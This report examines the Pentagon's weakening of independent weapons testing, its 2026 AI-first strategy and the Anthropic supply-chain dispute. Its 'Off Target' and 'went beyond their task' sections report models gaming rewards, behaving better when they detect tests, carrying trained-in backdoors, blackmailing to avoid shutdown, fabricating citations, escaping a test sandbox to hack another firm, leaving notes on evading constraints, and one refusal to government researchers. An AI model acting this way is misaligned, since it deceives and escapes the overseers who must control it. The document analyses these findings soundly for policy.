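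Anduril is right that a good test programme produces failures. If nothing ever goes wrong, the tests are probably too easy, and a fire in Oregon is better than one at an airbase full of troops. But a commander cannot tell from 2,000 hours of flying how often the drone fails, because Anduril did not give the results and Reuters could not determine how many flights had gone wrong. Anduril's defence also applies only to failures before fielding, and Ukrainian soldiers found the faults in the Altius after they had received it.

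### The cut to the operational test office

The operational test office that Congress created in 1983 lost most of its staff in 2025. On 27 May, Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). He gave managers seven days to notify the civilians losing their posts and to end contracts for outside support staff. He said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hindered rapid deployment of the best systems. He expected to save more than $300 million a year.

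Estimates of the office's staffing before the order vary. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) describes a cut from 126 authorised civilian posts, of which 106 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). At the time of the order, Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported 94 staff, including 82 civilians. The civilian cut was between 63% and 76%, depending on the starting figure. The office was back up to 45 civilian posts by September 2025.

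By January 2026 the cyber programme was back to nine of its original ten posts, but land warfare had only five of 19. The reorganisation also abolished the directorate for emerging technologies (Military Times, *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, 2026).

The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after four years between 237 and 266. Not all of the drop was lost scrutiny, since some programmes had finished testing, merged with others or been cancelled by the Pentagon. The office decided that others no longer needed oversight. Even with the shorter list, the remaining staff had more to do, because the number of programmes per authorised civilian post had risen from about two to almost four by January 2026.

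Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they did not know well. They lacked expertise in electronic warfare, a worrying gap because Russian jamming had defeated American drones in Ukraine. For about two months they also could not access a central store of test data, because the Institute for Defense Analyses managed it under one of the contracts Hegseth had stopped.

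GAO acknowledged that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. It warned of a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but did not identify any that had. This limits the case against the cut, although a smaller test office is also less likely to document such faults. In August 2026 members of the two armed services committees asked Hegseth what analysis had supported the cut and the claimed savings. They wrote that the department had not yet provided any such analysis (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

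Hegseth explained his wider reasoning in a November 2025 speech announcing a new acquisition system. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said. He meant that the Pentagon would accept more bad purchases so that fewer soldiers had to fight without the equipment they needed. That tradeoff is good when the main danger is wasting money on a disposable drone, but worse when a weapon has a hidden fault, because the acquisition risk becomes an operational risk once soldiers use it.

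### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth applied the same reasoning to AI in a six-page memorandum on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). The Defense Department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. Hegseth wanted an "AI-first" force and set up seven "pace-setting projects". One of them, Agent Network, would develop AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Another, GenAI.mil, would give frontier models to the department's three million civilian and military staff. Each project had six months to produce a first demonstration.

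A paragraph headed "Speed Wins" describes military AI as a race that will last for the foreseeable future. Hegseth then tells his staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't define alignment or offer evidence for the comparison, which became the subject of a dispute later in 2026. He next instructs the Chief Digital and AI Office, which coordinates the department's AI work, to set "deployment velocity" and cycle-time metrics for the pace-setting projects and report on them every month.

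Hegseth ordered the Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with vendors for the department to be able to deploy new frontier models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for future model purchases. He did not require staff to deploy every new model that quickly. He argued that models were improving so fast that the department could not keep working with ones that were "months or years old". There is some sense in this, because if a new model makes half as many mistakes as its predecessor, the department has to live with the extra mistakes while it waits for a thorough evaluation.

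In the memorandum, Hegseth treats testing mainly as an obstacle. He lists "test and evaluation and certification", along with problems in data sharing, contracting and hiring, among the "blockers" that his staff must eliminate when these inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding. He wanted officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". In a speech three days later, he said the department would treat these barriers as operational risks (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

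The memorandum calls for "continuous field experimentation", in which operators use a system, report problems within days and receive an updated version. It also calls for better simulation and measures of mission impact. The field experimentation resembles the Ukrainian method and has the same weakness, because operators can report only the errors they notice.

### What the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive

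Hegseth created a Barrier Removal Board that would meet monthly, overseen by the under secretary for research and engineering. The board has authority to "waive non-statutory requirements" and to refer other obstacles to senior officials for immediate resolution. It cannot waive requirements set by law, which include some important protections for testing.

The board cannot waive the 1983 law's rules on test plans, full production or the test office's independence. It also cannot excuse the office from giving Congress an unclassified version of any classified or restricted report. After the 2025 cut, Congress required the Secretary to request enough money each year for the office to do its job. The members who wrote to Hegseth argued that GAO's audit showed the department was not meeting that requirement.

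These laws cover much less AI than they appear to. Steckler writes that the law requires realistic field testing of all weapons, but according to POGO, a watchdog group, the test office's statutory duty covers major programmes and any others that its director or the Secretary designates. A frontier model that a headquarters uses to draft plans probably wouldn't be covered unless one of them designated it. Most rules about testing such software, including the 2024 manual on AI, are department policy rather than law, so the board could apparently waive them. Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomous weapons, is also policy. Hegseth didn't list the requirements he had in mind.

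The 2025 order had set the same limit when it directed the test office to eliminate functions that the law did not require. Together, the two decisions reduced independent testing towards the legal minimum just as the department began to rely more on a technology that the law hardly mentions.

### How pressure to deploy weakens verification

A service can avoid some tests without asking for a waiver. Programmes on the middle tier of acquisition, a route for prototypes and rapid fielding, bypass many of the usual steps and fall outside the test office's formal mandate. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more of them, and by February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of about 110. Members of its staff told GAO that the services might use this route to escape operational testing. A programme manager whose weapon is late has an obvious reason to prefer a route with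 fewer tests. But the staff did not report any service doing this, and many of the 110 programmes may be simple enough not to need the office's oversight.

The new metrics strengthen that reason. If a project leader spent 60 more days testing a planning tool, the delay would show up in the next monthly report to the deputy secretary, but a strike on the wrong building that the tests prevented would not appear in any report. Army officials faced a similar choice with the Sergeant York gun, when waiting for better test results risked losing a good price.

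Hegseth also wanted future funding to depend mainly on how much people use a system and on its impact on missions. Measuring mission impact could reward reliability if officials define it well. But counting logins is much easier than measuring the effect of software on a campaign, so usage may end up counting for more. Staff who accept every recommendation will also get through more of them than staff who check each one, so a usage score could rise with automation bias. The memorandum requires no comparable measure of error rates or of how much testing a system has passed.

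Companies will respond to the same incentives. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a law firm's advice to contractors, predicted that the department might choose suppliers partly by how often they update their products, and that the board would shorten the time for testing. A supplier that delays a model by a month for more safety checks could lose a contract to a faster competitor.

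With less time and fewer independent testers, officials will be tempted to rely on developers' own benchmarks, which will usually be the fullest results available 30 days after a model's release. Hegseth did not tell them to do so, but the only benchmarks he ordered the department to create were for "model objectivity", meaning truthful answers free of ideological tuning. These would not show whether a model can tell a military truck from a civilian one.

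General benchmarks are a poor substitute for testing a model on a particular military job, because reliability varies so much from task to task. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites HalluLens, a benchmark on which frontier models made up answers to roughly 27 to 85% of short factual questions, and to as many as 94% of questions about things that do not exist. Newer models may do better, but a staff officer needs to know how often the model is wrong about Iranian air defences, and its developer is unlikely to have checked. Developers also have a commercial interest in choosing benchmarks that make their models look good.

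Kane and Chaudhry say many of the barriers the Pentagon removed were long overdue for removal, but they criticize it for not building up its capacity to evaluate models at the same time. They also argue that rushed evaluation can slow adoption, because operators stop using systems they do not trust. Steckler gives an example from 2024, when the US Navy was fighting the Houthis in Yemen. An AI software update reached a warship quickly enough, but the captain delayed installing it because of uncertainty about using the system in combat.

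### When the model in use is not the model that testers evaluated

Even if nobody waives a test, frequent updates can leave testers evaluating a model that the military is about to replace.

Suppose a developer releases a new model every U days, and the department fields each one 30 days after its release. Testers start work on the day of release and take T days. Each model enters service on day 30 and leaves on day U + 30, when its successor arrives, so it serves for U days. If the evaluation ends during that period, the model serves with a finished evaluation from day T until day U + 30. As a share of its time in service, that is:

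(U + 30 − T)/U

If staff get a new model every 120 days, and a 90-day evaluation of each model begins 30 days before they start using it, they use the model for 60 days before the results arrive and 60 days afterwards. The share of its use that comes after the results is therefore (120 + 30 − 90)/120, or one half. If the evaluation takes 150 days, the share is zero however good the testing is, because the results arrive on the day the model is replaced.

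The same formula gives these shares for other schedules:

| Days between new models | 30-day evaluation | 60-day evaluation | 90-day evaluation | 150-day evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 120 | 100% | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| 180 | 100% | 83% | 67% | 33% |
| 360 | 100% | 92% | 83% | 67% |

The formula assumes that testers can begin on the day of release. If they have to wait until the department has installed the model on its own networks on day 30, the share for a 90-day evaluation and a 120-day cycle falls from 50% to 25%. If the developer gives them access 30 days before release, the share rises to 75% without delaying anyone.

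The testing workload also grows with the number of suppliers. By May 2026 the department had cleared eight suppliers for its most highly classified networks, according to Kane and Chaudhry. If each released a model every 120 days and each evaluation took 90 days, testers would have about six evaluations under way at any time. They would also need to repeat part of the work for each important use, since a model that summarises reports well may be bad at choosing targets.

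An old evaluation still has some use when a new model arrives. If testers keep a fixed set of military questions and run it automatically on each version, they may find within hours that the new model has become worse at something. That could bring T below 30 days for simple jobs. Trials of how people use a model are harder to shorten, because soldiers have to learn how it behaves before anyone can see whether they trust it too much. A fixed set of questions can also miss a new kind of error, like the training levels in the coin game.

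The department could also keep the old model in service until testers have finished with the new one. In the first example, staff would then always use an evaluated model, but they would get each one 60 days later than under the 30-day rule, and the model in use would be 150 days old on average instead of 90. For drafting routine correspondence, having a better model 60 days sooner is probably worth a few undiscovered errors. But an undiscovered error in recommending targets could kill people before the evaluation is finished, so the old model would have to be much worse than the new one to justify replacing it early.

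## The dispute over "imperfect alignment", 2026

When Hegseth told his staff in January that slow fielding was riskier than "imperfect alignment", he did not explain what he meant by the term. CNAS found a definition in the lexicon of the department's Chief Digital and AI Office, which treats alignment as a measure of whether AI models "represent human preferences or values" in what they do. This definition doesn't settle whose preferences count. A commander may want a model that carries out every lawful order, while its developer may want to rule out some uses. By March, the Pentagon and one of its suppliers were in court over a disagreement of this kind.

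Few of the critics want the department to slow down. CNAS calls its urgency appropriate, and Scharre wrote in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) that the strategy "rightly focuses on speed". The critics disagree with Hegseth about how much assurance has to come with speed.

### The case for moving fast

Armies can't choose a perfect system because none exists. CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) describes reliable alignment of frontier models as an open scientific problem. A department that waited for a solution might wait for decades while its rivals practised using AI. Until then, its staff officers, who also make mistakes, would work without AI's help.

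Delay also kills people, but those deaths are harder to count. Investigators can count the dead when faulty software sends a missile to the wrong building, but nobody blames the test schedule when a patrol dies in an ambush that software still in testing would have spotted. An official therefore has more to fear from approving a bad system than from holding back a good one, so a bureaucracy left to itself will probably wait too long. Hegseth's instruction makes most sense as a correction for that bias.

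People also learn things from using a system that they don't learn from testing it. Patriot's clock error was discovered because Israeli crews left the system running for longer than any tester had thought to, and Ukrainian developers improved Delta within days because units were using it in combat.

There is also a military reason for speed. Scharre expects swarms of autonomous drones to present defenders with a threat that changes too fast for people to follow, so defenders will need more autonomy of their own. A force that insisted on human approval of every shot could lose to one that did not. But he blames the Pentagon's delays on slow purchasing, rigid bureaucracies and military cultures that resist change, rather than on safety policies. If he is right, the department could remove most of the delay without giving up most of the tests.

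### How fast is China moving?

The argument about rivals is mainly about China, and the public evidence is thin. CNAS says that Beijing sees AI as central to modern conflict and as a chance to disrupt American military superiority, and that the People's Liberation Army has been "looking to integrate" large language models into its command and intelligence systems. That phrase does not establish that the army has fielded them, and CNAS gives no numbers or dates.

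Two of the works that CNAS cites support different conclusions. Sunny Cheung and Kai-shing Lau wrote in 2025 about military and police systems that use models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Sam Bresnick's 2024 study for Georgetown University, *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, examined the technological obstacles that Chinese experts see to using AI in war. Those obstacles suggest that the United States may have more time than talk of a race implies, although Chinese models have improved a great deal since 2024.

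The Chinese government's public position on controllability is cautious. In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks, it proposed banning autonomous weapons that, among other things, nobody can stop once activated. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither statement required China to give up much. The proposed ban was so narrow that an army could build highly autonomous weapons without breaking it. China also has no public equivalent of GAO's audits that would show how well its forces test what they field.

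This uncertainty weakens any argument for skipping a particular test because of China's pace. If Chinese forces are fielding AI quickly and carelessly, some of their systems will fail, and the United States would gain little by copying them. If they are fielding it quickly and well, the United States has a much stronger reason to move fast, but also a much stronger reason to learn how to test quickly. As in the racing model, officials' beliefs about a rival can lead them to cut safety whether or not those beliefs are true.

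### Why speed may demand tighter alignment

Commanders want AI so that they can make more decisions in less time. As a system makes more decisions, any mismatch between intent and behaviour will occur more often, and people with less time will catch fewer of those mismatches.

Some hypothetical numbers make the argument clearer. Suppose a headquarters uses a decision-support system for N decisions a day. A share p of its recommendations don't serve the commander's intent, and the staff catch a share c of those. The number that get through each day is:

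N × p × (1 − c)

If there are 100 decisions a day, 1% of them are mismatches, and staff catch 90% of those, then 100 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.1 mismatches a day go uncaught, or one every ten days.

Now suppose the commander raises the pace to 1,000 decisions a day with the same staff. If ten officers each spend eight hours a day on reviews, they would have less than five minutes for each recommendation, down from 48. If they catch only half of the mismatches, 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 5 go uncaught each day. Ten times as many decisions therefore produce 50 times as many uncaught mismatches, even though the software hasn't changed.

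Getting back to 0.1 a day without slowing down or improving the review would require a mismatch rate of 0.1/(1,000 × 0.5), or 0.02%. By the rule for trials without a failure, 300 clean trials support a claim that the rate is at most 1%, but supporting a claim of at most 0.02% takes about 15,000. At 30 trials a day, testing would take 500 days instead of ten.

The headquarters could also improve its review. Each row below keeps uncaught mismatches at 0.1 a day with 1,000 decisions:

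| Share of mismatches caught | Highest tolerable mismatch rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 300 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 50% | 0.02% | 15,000 |
| 0% | 0.01% | 30,000 |

A review that catches half of the mismatches helps little, because it only lets the software make twice as many for the same number to get through. Catching 99% would let the software make a hundred times as many, but the officers would have to catch a much larger share than before in a tenth of the time.

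The weakest part of the calculation is how far c falls in practice. Scharre expects it to fall a long way, because people won't be able to supervise everything AI does at machine speed and will have to trust it. The crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had about a minute to decide. But software could sort the recommendations and send only the doubtful ones to the staff, who would then have more time for each. That would work if the recommendations it flagged as doubtful were the ones more likely to be wrong.

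Scharre's examples from cyberspace show that when nobody can intervene in time, much can depend on limits that designers built in beforehand. Stuxnet, a cyber weapon aimed at Iranian centrifuges, spread to computers in 150 countries, but its safeguards prevented collateral damage. NotPetya, a Russian worm released in 2017 without such safeguards, spread beyond its Ukrainian targets and caused $10 billion in damage.

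### What the calculation leaves out

A supporter of speed can reasonably reply that the benefits grow too, since a headquarters that makes ten times as many decisions also makes ten times as many good ones. The share of decisions with uncaught mismatches rose only fivefold, from 0.1% to 0.5%. Restoring the old share would require a mismatch rate of 0.2%, which takes about 1,500 clean trials to demonstrate, rather than 15,000.

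Counting per day rather than per decision changes the answer by a factor of ten. Counting per decision seems fairer when the extra decisions are as useful as the first ones and the harms simply add up, but often those conditions don't hold. Staff tend to deal with the most important targets first, so the thousandth decision of the day is probably worth less than the tenth. Some mistakes also do disproportionate damage. One wrong strike can widen a war. After Patriot's second friendly-fire shootdown, the Air Force all but stopped it from firing, and Scharre considers that loss of trust worse than the shootdowns themselves. If a force can survive only a few such mistakes, the daily total matters more than the rate per decision.

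The software should also be judged against people rather than against perfection. Suppose that unaided officers make 100 decisions a day, get 2% wrong and catch half of their own mistakes. One mistake a day gets through, so the error rate is 1%, twice that of the hurried headquarters with AI. If the software takes over decisions that people would have made anyway, it is an improvement even at 1,000 a day. If it makes possible strikes that nobody would otherwise have ordered, its mistakes are additional. Supporters and critics of speed could both learn a lot from measurements of how often officers err at the same task under the same pressure.

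Finally, testing is worth doing only if the harm it prevents exceeds the cost of the delay. In hypothetical numbers again, suppose testing and the repairs that follow reduce uncaught mismatches from 5 a day to 0.1, one uncaught mismatch in 100 costs a life, and the system stays in service for 1,000 days. Testing then saves:

4.9 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 49 lives

If the tests take 500 days and an average of 0.1 lives are lost each day without the system, the delay leads to 50 deaths, about as many as testing would prevent. If automation lets the testers run 300 trials a day, the delay falls to 50 days and only five lives are lost, so testing is clearly worthwhile. But if a new model replaces the system after 120 days, testing saves only about six lives, and any delay longer than about 59 days does more harm than good.

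This last result favours Hegseth, because a long evaluation of each version is a poor use of time when models change quickly. It also shows why it matters so much whether a fault survives from one version to the next, because the benefit of finding a lasting fault includes the lives saved in every later version.

The department could start at 100 decisions a day, rather than 1,000 or none, and review them carefully while the trials continue. Over 500 days, at the original rates, about 50 mismatches would get through, causing about 0.5 deaths. The force would get at least a tenth of the benefit of 1,000 a day, and probably more if the staff used the system where it helped most. The staff would learn more slowly, catching 0.9 mismatches a day instead of five. But at 1,000 decisions a day, 50 times as many mismatches would go unnoticed and teach them nothing.

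### When many units use the same model

Multiplying rates like this gives an average, which can hide a disaster. Suppose ten headquarters each make 100 decisions a day with a 1% mismatch rate. If their errors are independent, the headquarters will together make about ten errors on a typical day and almost never more than 25.

Suppose instead that all ten use the same model, which is right every time except when the enemy uses a particular decoy. The decoy appears everywhere on one day in 100. The average is still ten mismatches a day, but all 1,000 mismatches in a 100-day period happen on the same day, across every headquarters. An enemy who found this weakness would save the decoy for the day of an attack.

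Shared models also make review less reliable. If one model makes a mistake in 10% of cases and an independent model misses 10% of those mistakes, an undetected mistake remains in 1% of all cases. If the second model learned the same mistake, it could miss nearly all of them. CNAS warns that one dominant model could become a single point of failure and suggests that agencies buy from at least two independent developers, so that one model can check another. Two developers may not be enough if their models were trained on much of the same text.

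Sharing a model has advantages, since one repair fixes it at all ten headquarters and an alert officer at any of them can warn the rest. But 15,000 trials of that model without a failure against the same few decoys provide much less evidence than 15,000 independent trials would.

### "Off Target"

CNAS published its working paper *Off Target* in March 2026. In the calculation above, making an unreliable system more capable reduces p, but making a misaligned system more capable may only make it better at finding the wrong targets.

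CNAS thinks the way companies now train frontier models adds to the problem. Since late 2024, more of their progress has come from reinforcement learning, which also reinforces any trick that earns the reward without completing the task. In research at Anthropic, models that learned to cheat this way became more prone to sabotage and deception in unrelated tasks.

CNAS acknowledges that the record is mixed on whether greater capability makes misalignment worse. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 were more capable than their predecessors and unusually prone to gaming their rewards, but later models from both companies were more capable still and misbehaved less.

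In some of Anthropic's misalignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10% for the previous version. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the parts of the network associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more. The rule for clean trials holds only if a system behaves the same way in trials as in use. If a model behaves better when it recognises a trial, 15,000 clean trials may be no better than 300 as evidence of how it will behave in use.

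Anthropic's researchers also trained models to behave well until a particular trigger appeared. These models passed standard safety tests, and the hidden behaviour survived further training meant to remove it. This shows that tests could miss hidden behaviour introduced by a saboteur or an unlucky training run. Because the researchers put the behaviour there themselves, the experiment doesn't establish that ordinary training produces it.

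In CNAS's most dramatic example, leading models given access to a fictional company's email often blackmailed an executive to avoid being shut down. CNAS notes that critics found the scenario unrealistic and that misbehaviour in real use has been milder. But it reports that GPT-5 sometimes knowingly made up facts and citations in conversations representative of ordinary use, which is a more likely danger for an intelligence analyst than blackmail.

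Aligning models may be harder for military work than for civilian work. Developers mostly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. An armed force may need a model to withhold information from people without clearance, deceive an enemy and help to use force, but to do so only when authorised. CNAS says there has been little research on whether military settings make misbehaviour more likely.

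The paper argues that alignment could become the main limit on military AI. Until recently, frontier models were not good enough to run a long operation unsupervised, so restricting their access made little difference. A model that plans well is more useful when connected to command systems, and one that is good at cyber operations is more useful with access to the open internet. Commanders can safely give a model that access only if they trust what it will do. A country with better assurance could therefore get more out of the same model, and tighter alignment would add to the country's speed.

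That outcome isn't certain, since commanders can also grant access without good reason to trust the model, and monthly reports on deployment speed encourage them to.

CNAS also recommends exercises in which a red team plays the part of a misaligned model. The team gets the access the model would have, such as to email accounts or code, and tries to do harm without triggering the safeguards. The exercise measures c rather than p, so it is useful even when nobody can say how well aligned the model is.

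### Models that went beyond their task

By the summer of 2026, some of the evidence came from outside contrived experiments. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity test had left their isolated environment and broken into another company's systems to find the test answers. No one had told them to. According to CNAS, OpenAI apparently didn't know about the break-in for about a week.

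CNAS also cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, which found that at least one in six successful completions of its hardest tasks involved cheating. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute reported that every frontier model it tested had cheated or tried to. CNAS also points to a Reuters report that an OpenAI agent left notes in the company's systems, apparently for future versions of itself, on how models could escape OpenAI's internal constraints.

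These findings don't give a mismatch rate for military work. The models in the July incident were taking a hacking test, and METR's figure covers only its hardest tasks. A model that summarises reports on a closed network has fewer ways to exceed its instructions. But a model that cheats can appear to succeed, and a tester who checks only the result would record the cheating as a success.

The 30 days in Hegseth's rule start when a model is publicly released. If a developer withheld a model because it had exceeded its authorised scope in internal tests, the 30 days would never begin, and the developer's caution would protect the department. Supporters of the rule can fairly say it should work this way. But this protection depends on developers being willing to give up a launch, and the rule gives them a commercial reason to go ahead. The July incident also shows that a developer can be slow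 to notice what its own models have done.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The argument over reliability became a legal dispute when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for everything the law allows. The fullest public account is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the defence department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on mass surveillance and autonomous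 warfare.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given how serious a mistake could be. He wrote that the limits came from the company's knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not second-guessing the department's operational expertise. He argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. In a public statement on 26 February 2026, he accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

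Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" and Claude's capabilities "exquisite", but said no supplier would ever hold a veto over the department. Three days later he publicly accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military.

The Pentagon's case is stronger than that language suggests. Voters can remove a president who misuses force, but not the head of a software company. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a supplier that can withhold critical technology or put conditions on its use creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. No commander under missile attack would want to call a supplier for an exception, but Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering,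 said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get one.

Anthropic could not have enforced its limits during an operation, however, because they existed only in the contract. The company could not see the department's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the usage limits.

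The phrase "all lawful uses" combines two questions that would be easier to answer separately. The first is the technical question of whether Claude can reliably control a weapon, which the department could investigate by testing a particular weapon in stated conditions. The second is whether to accept the remaining risk, which is a decision for accountable officials. A use can be lawful even if a model does it badly, so winning the argument about authority would not make Claude more reliable. But knowing its model well doesn't give a developer the right to decide how a country fights.

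A compromise may have been possible. OpenAI said in July that its own Pentagon contracts allow no use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It also said companies should help to inform such decisions, "not make them alone". If the contracts are as strict as they sound, the department accepted from OpenAI much of what it had refused to accept from Anthropic. But in an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei had dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater".

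### The supply-chain-risk designation

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and on 3 March he did so under two laws.

Michael gave the government's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, that the model could degrade over time, and that the department would be operating a "black box" with possible hidden biases or backdoors. He was making an argument about alignment, that nobody can inspect a neural network well enough to be sure it will do what commanders intend. Critics of the January strategy have the same worry.

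The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, and it dropped the claim that Anthropic could access models already in use. Its remaining objection was that it distrusted the company. Any concern about black-box models applies equally to those from the suppliers that replaced Anthropic.

The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. It held that the designation under the first law, section 3252, was unlawful because that law concerns sabotage by an adversary. It also held that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The judge noted that Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say they were "very close" to a deal. Her ruling left the department free to choose its suppliers. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reported that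 Michael announced on 3 September that Anthropic was still a designated risk.

The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, by two votes to one on 25 September. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, that law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a system, and the majority held that the person need not be hostile. The majority found it sufficient that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations.

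According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court's majority found it reasonable to fear that people would die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority cited a case in which Claude had refused to answer researchers at a government agency. The dissenting judge thought FASCSA also required malicious intent.

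The majority had a point about refusals, because a model that declines a lawful request in combat fails to do what the commander intends, whatever its developer meant by the training. But the evidence was weak. The California court's record shows that the agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was using the commercial version of Claude rather than the one for national security users, and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The ruling may also be too broad. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics company that won't send its employees into a war zone without protection would now be a supply-chain risk.

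Because the two courts interpreted different laws, both rulings stand. An injunction blocks the first designation, while the second lets the Pentagon keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that, as of 11 September, the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. Little of what its testers had learned about Claude would apply to the replacements, and the department would have one fewer independent developer whose models it could use to check the others.

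On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet announced a decision.

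## AI-aided targeting from Project Maven to the 2026 Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's products. American forces still used Anthropic's model Claude in the war, as part of the Maven Smart System, which helps staff find, rank and attack targets. Maven is a decision-support system, so the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover it. The main protection against its errors is the staff who review its output, and the faster it works, the less time they have for each target.

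### From an image to a list of targets

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because it was collecting far more images than its analysts could look at. As an example of the problem, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites a 2022 estimate by the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. Google worked on the project at first but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, became the main contractor.

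The platform that Palantir built combines the project's image-recognition models with many other sources. For a target that nobody knew about beforehand, such as a missile launcher on the move, the process runs roughly like this:

1. Computer-vision models scan satellite images and drone video, and draw a yellow box around anything that resembles a military object.
2. An analyst confirms or rejects the label.
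3. Maven shows the object on a map together with radar, intercepted signals and other intelligence. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024.
4. A user selects the object as a possible target, and the software ranks the aircraft or missiles that could hit it by time to strike, distance and fuel.
5. After lawyers and commanders have reviewed the target, a user can order the strike from the same screen and watch the result.

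Language models came later. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), Claude ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. Both affect the human review that follows. An officer can reject targets on a ranked list but may never look at those near the bottom, and a lawyer who starts from a draft justification has to notice what it leaves out. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe this as structuring the decision before the human enters it.

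The military handles bases and buildings it has known about for years differently. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that Central Command keeps a list of such targets, compiled over decades and subject to scrutiny by military lawyers. Reviewers look at the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A building already on the list doesn't have to be found by a computer-vision model, so the check on the model's label may never happen. Maven starts from the database record instead, and any error in that record carries through everything the software builds on it.

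Maven's benefits are large. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the project, said staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it. They moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq in exercises in 2023 and 2024, using about 20 people where the earlier cell had more than 2,000. If software does the gathering, analysts could in principle both work faster and check more carefully.

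### How often Maven is right

The best-known accuracy figures come from the same corps. In February 2024 Bloomberg reported that the corps's analysts correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, and Maven about 60%. Maven's score fell below 30% in snow. Military Times still cited the 60% figure in March 2026, and no newer one seems to be public. CSIS writes that performance has improved dramatically since 2024 "by all accounts", but gives no measurement.

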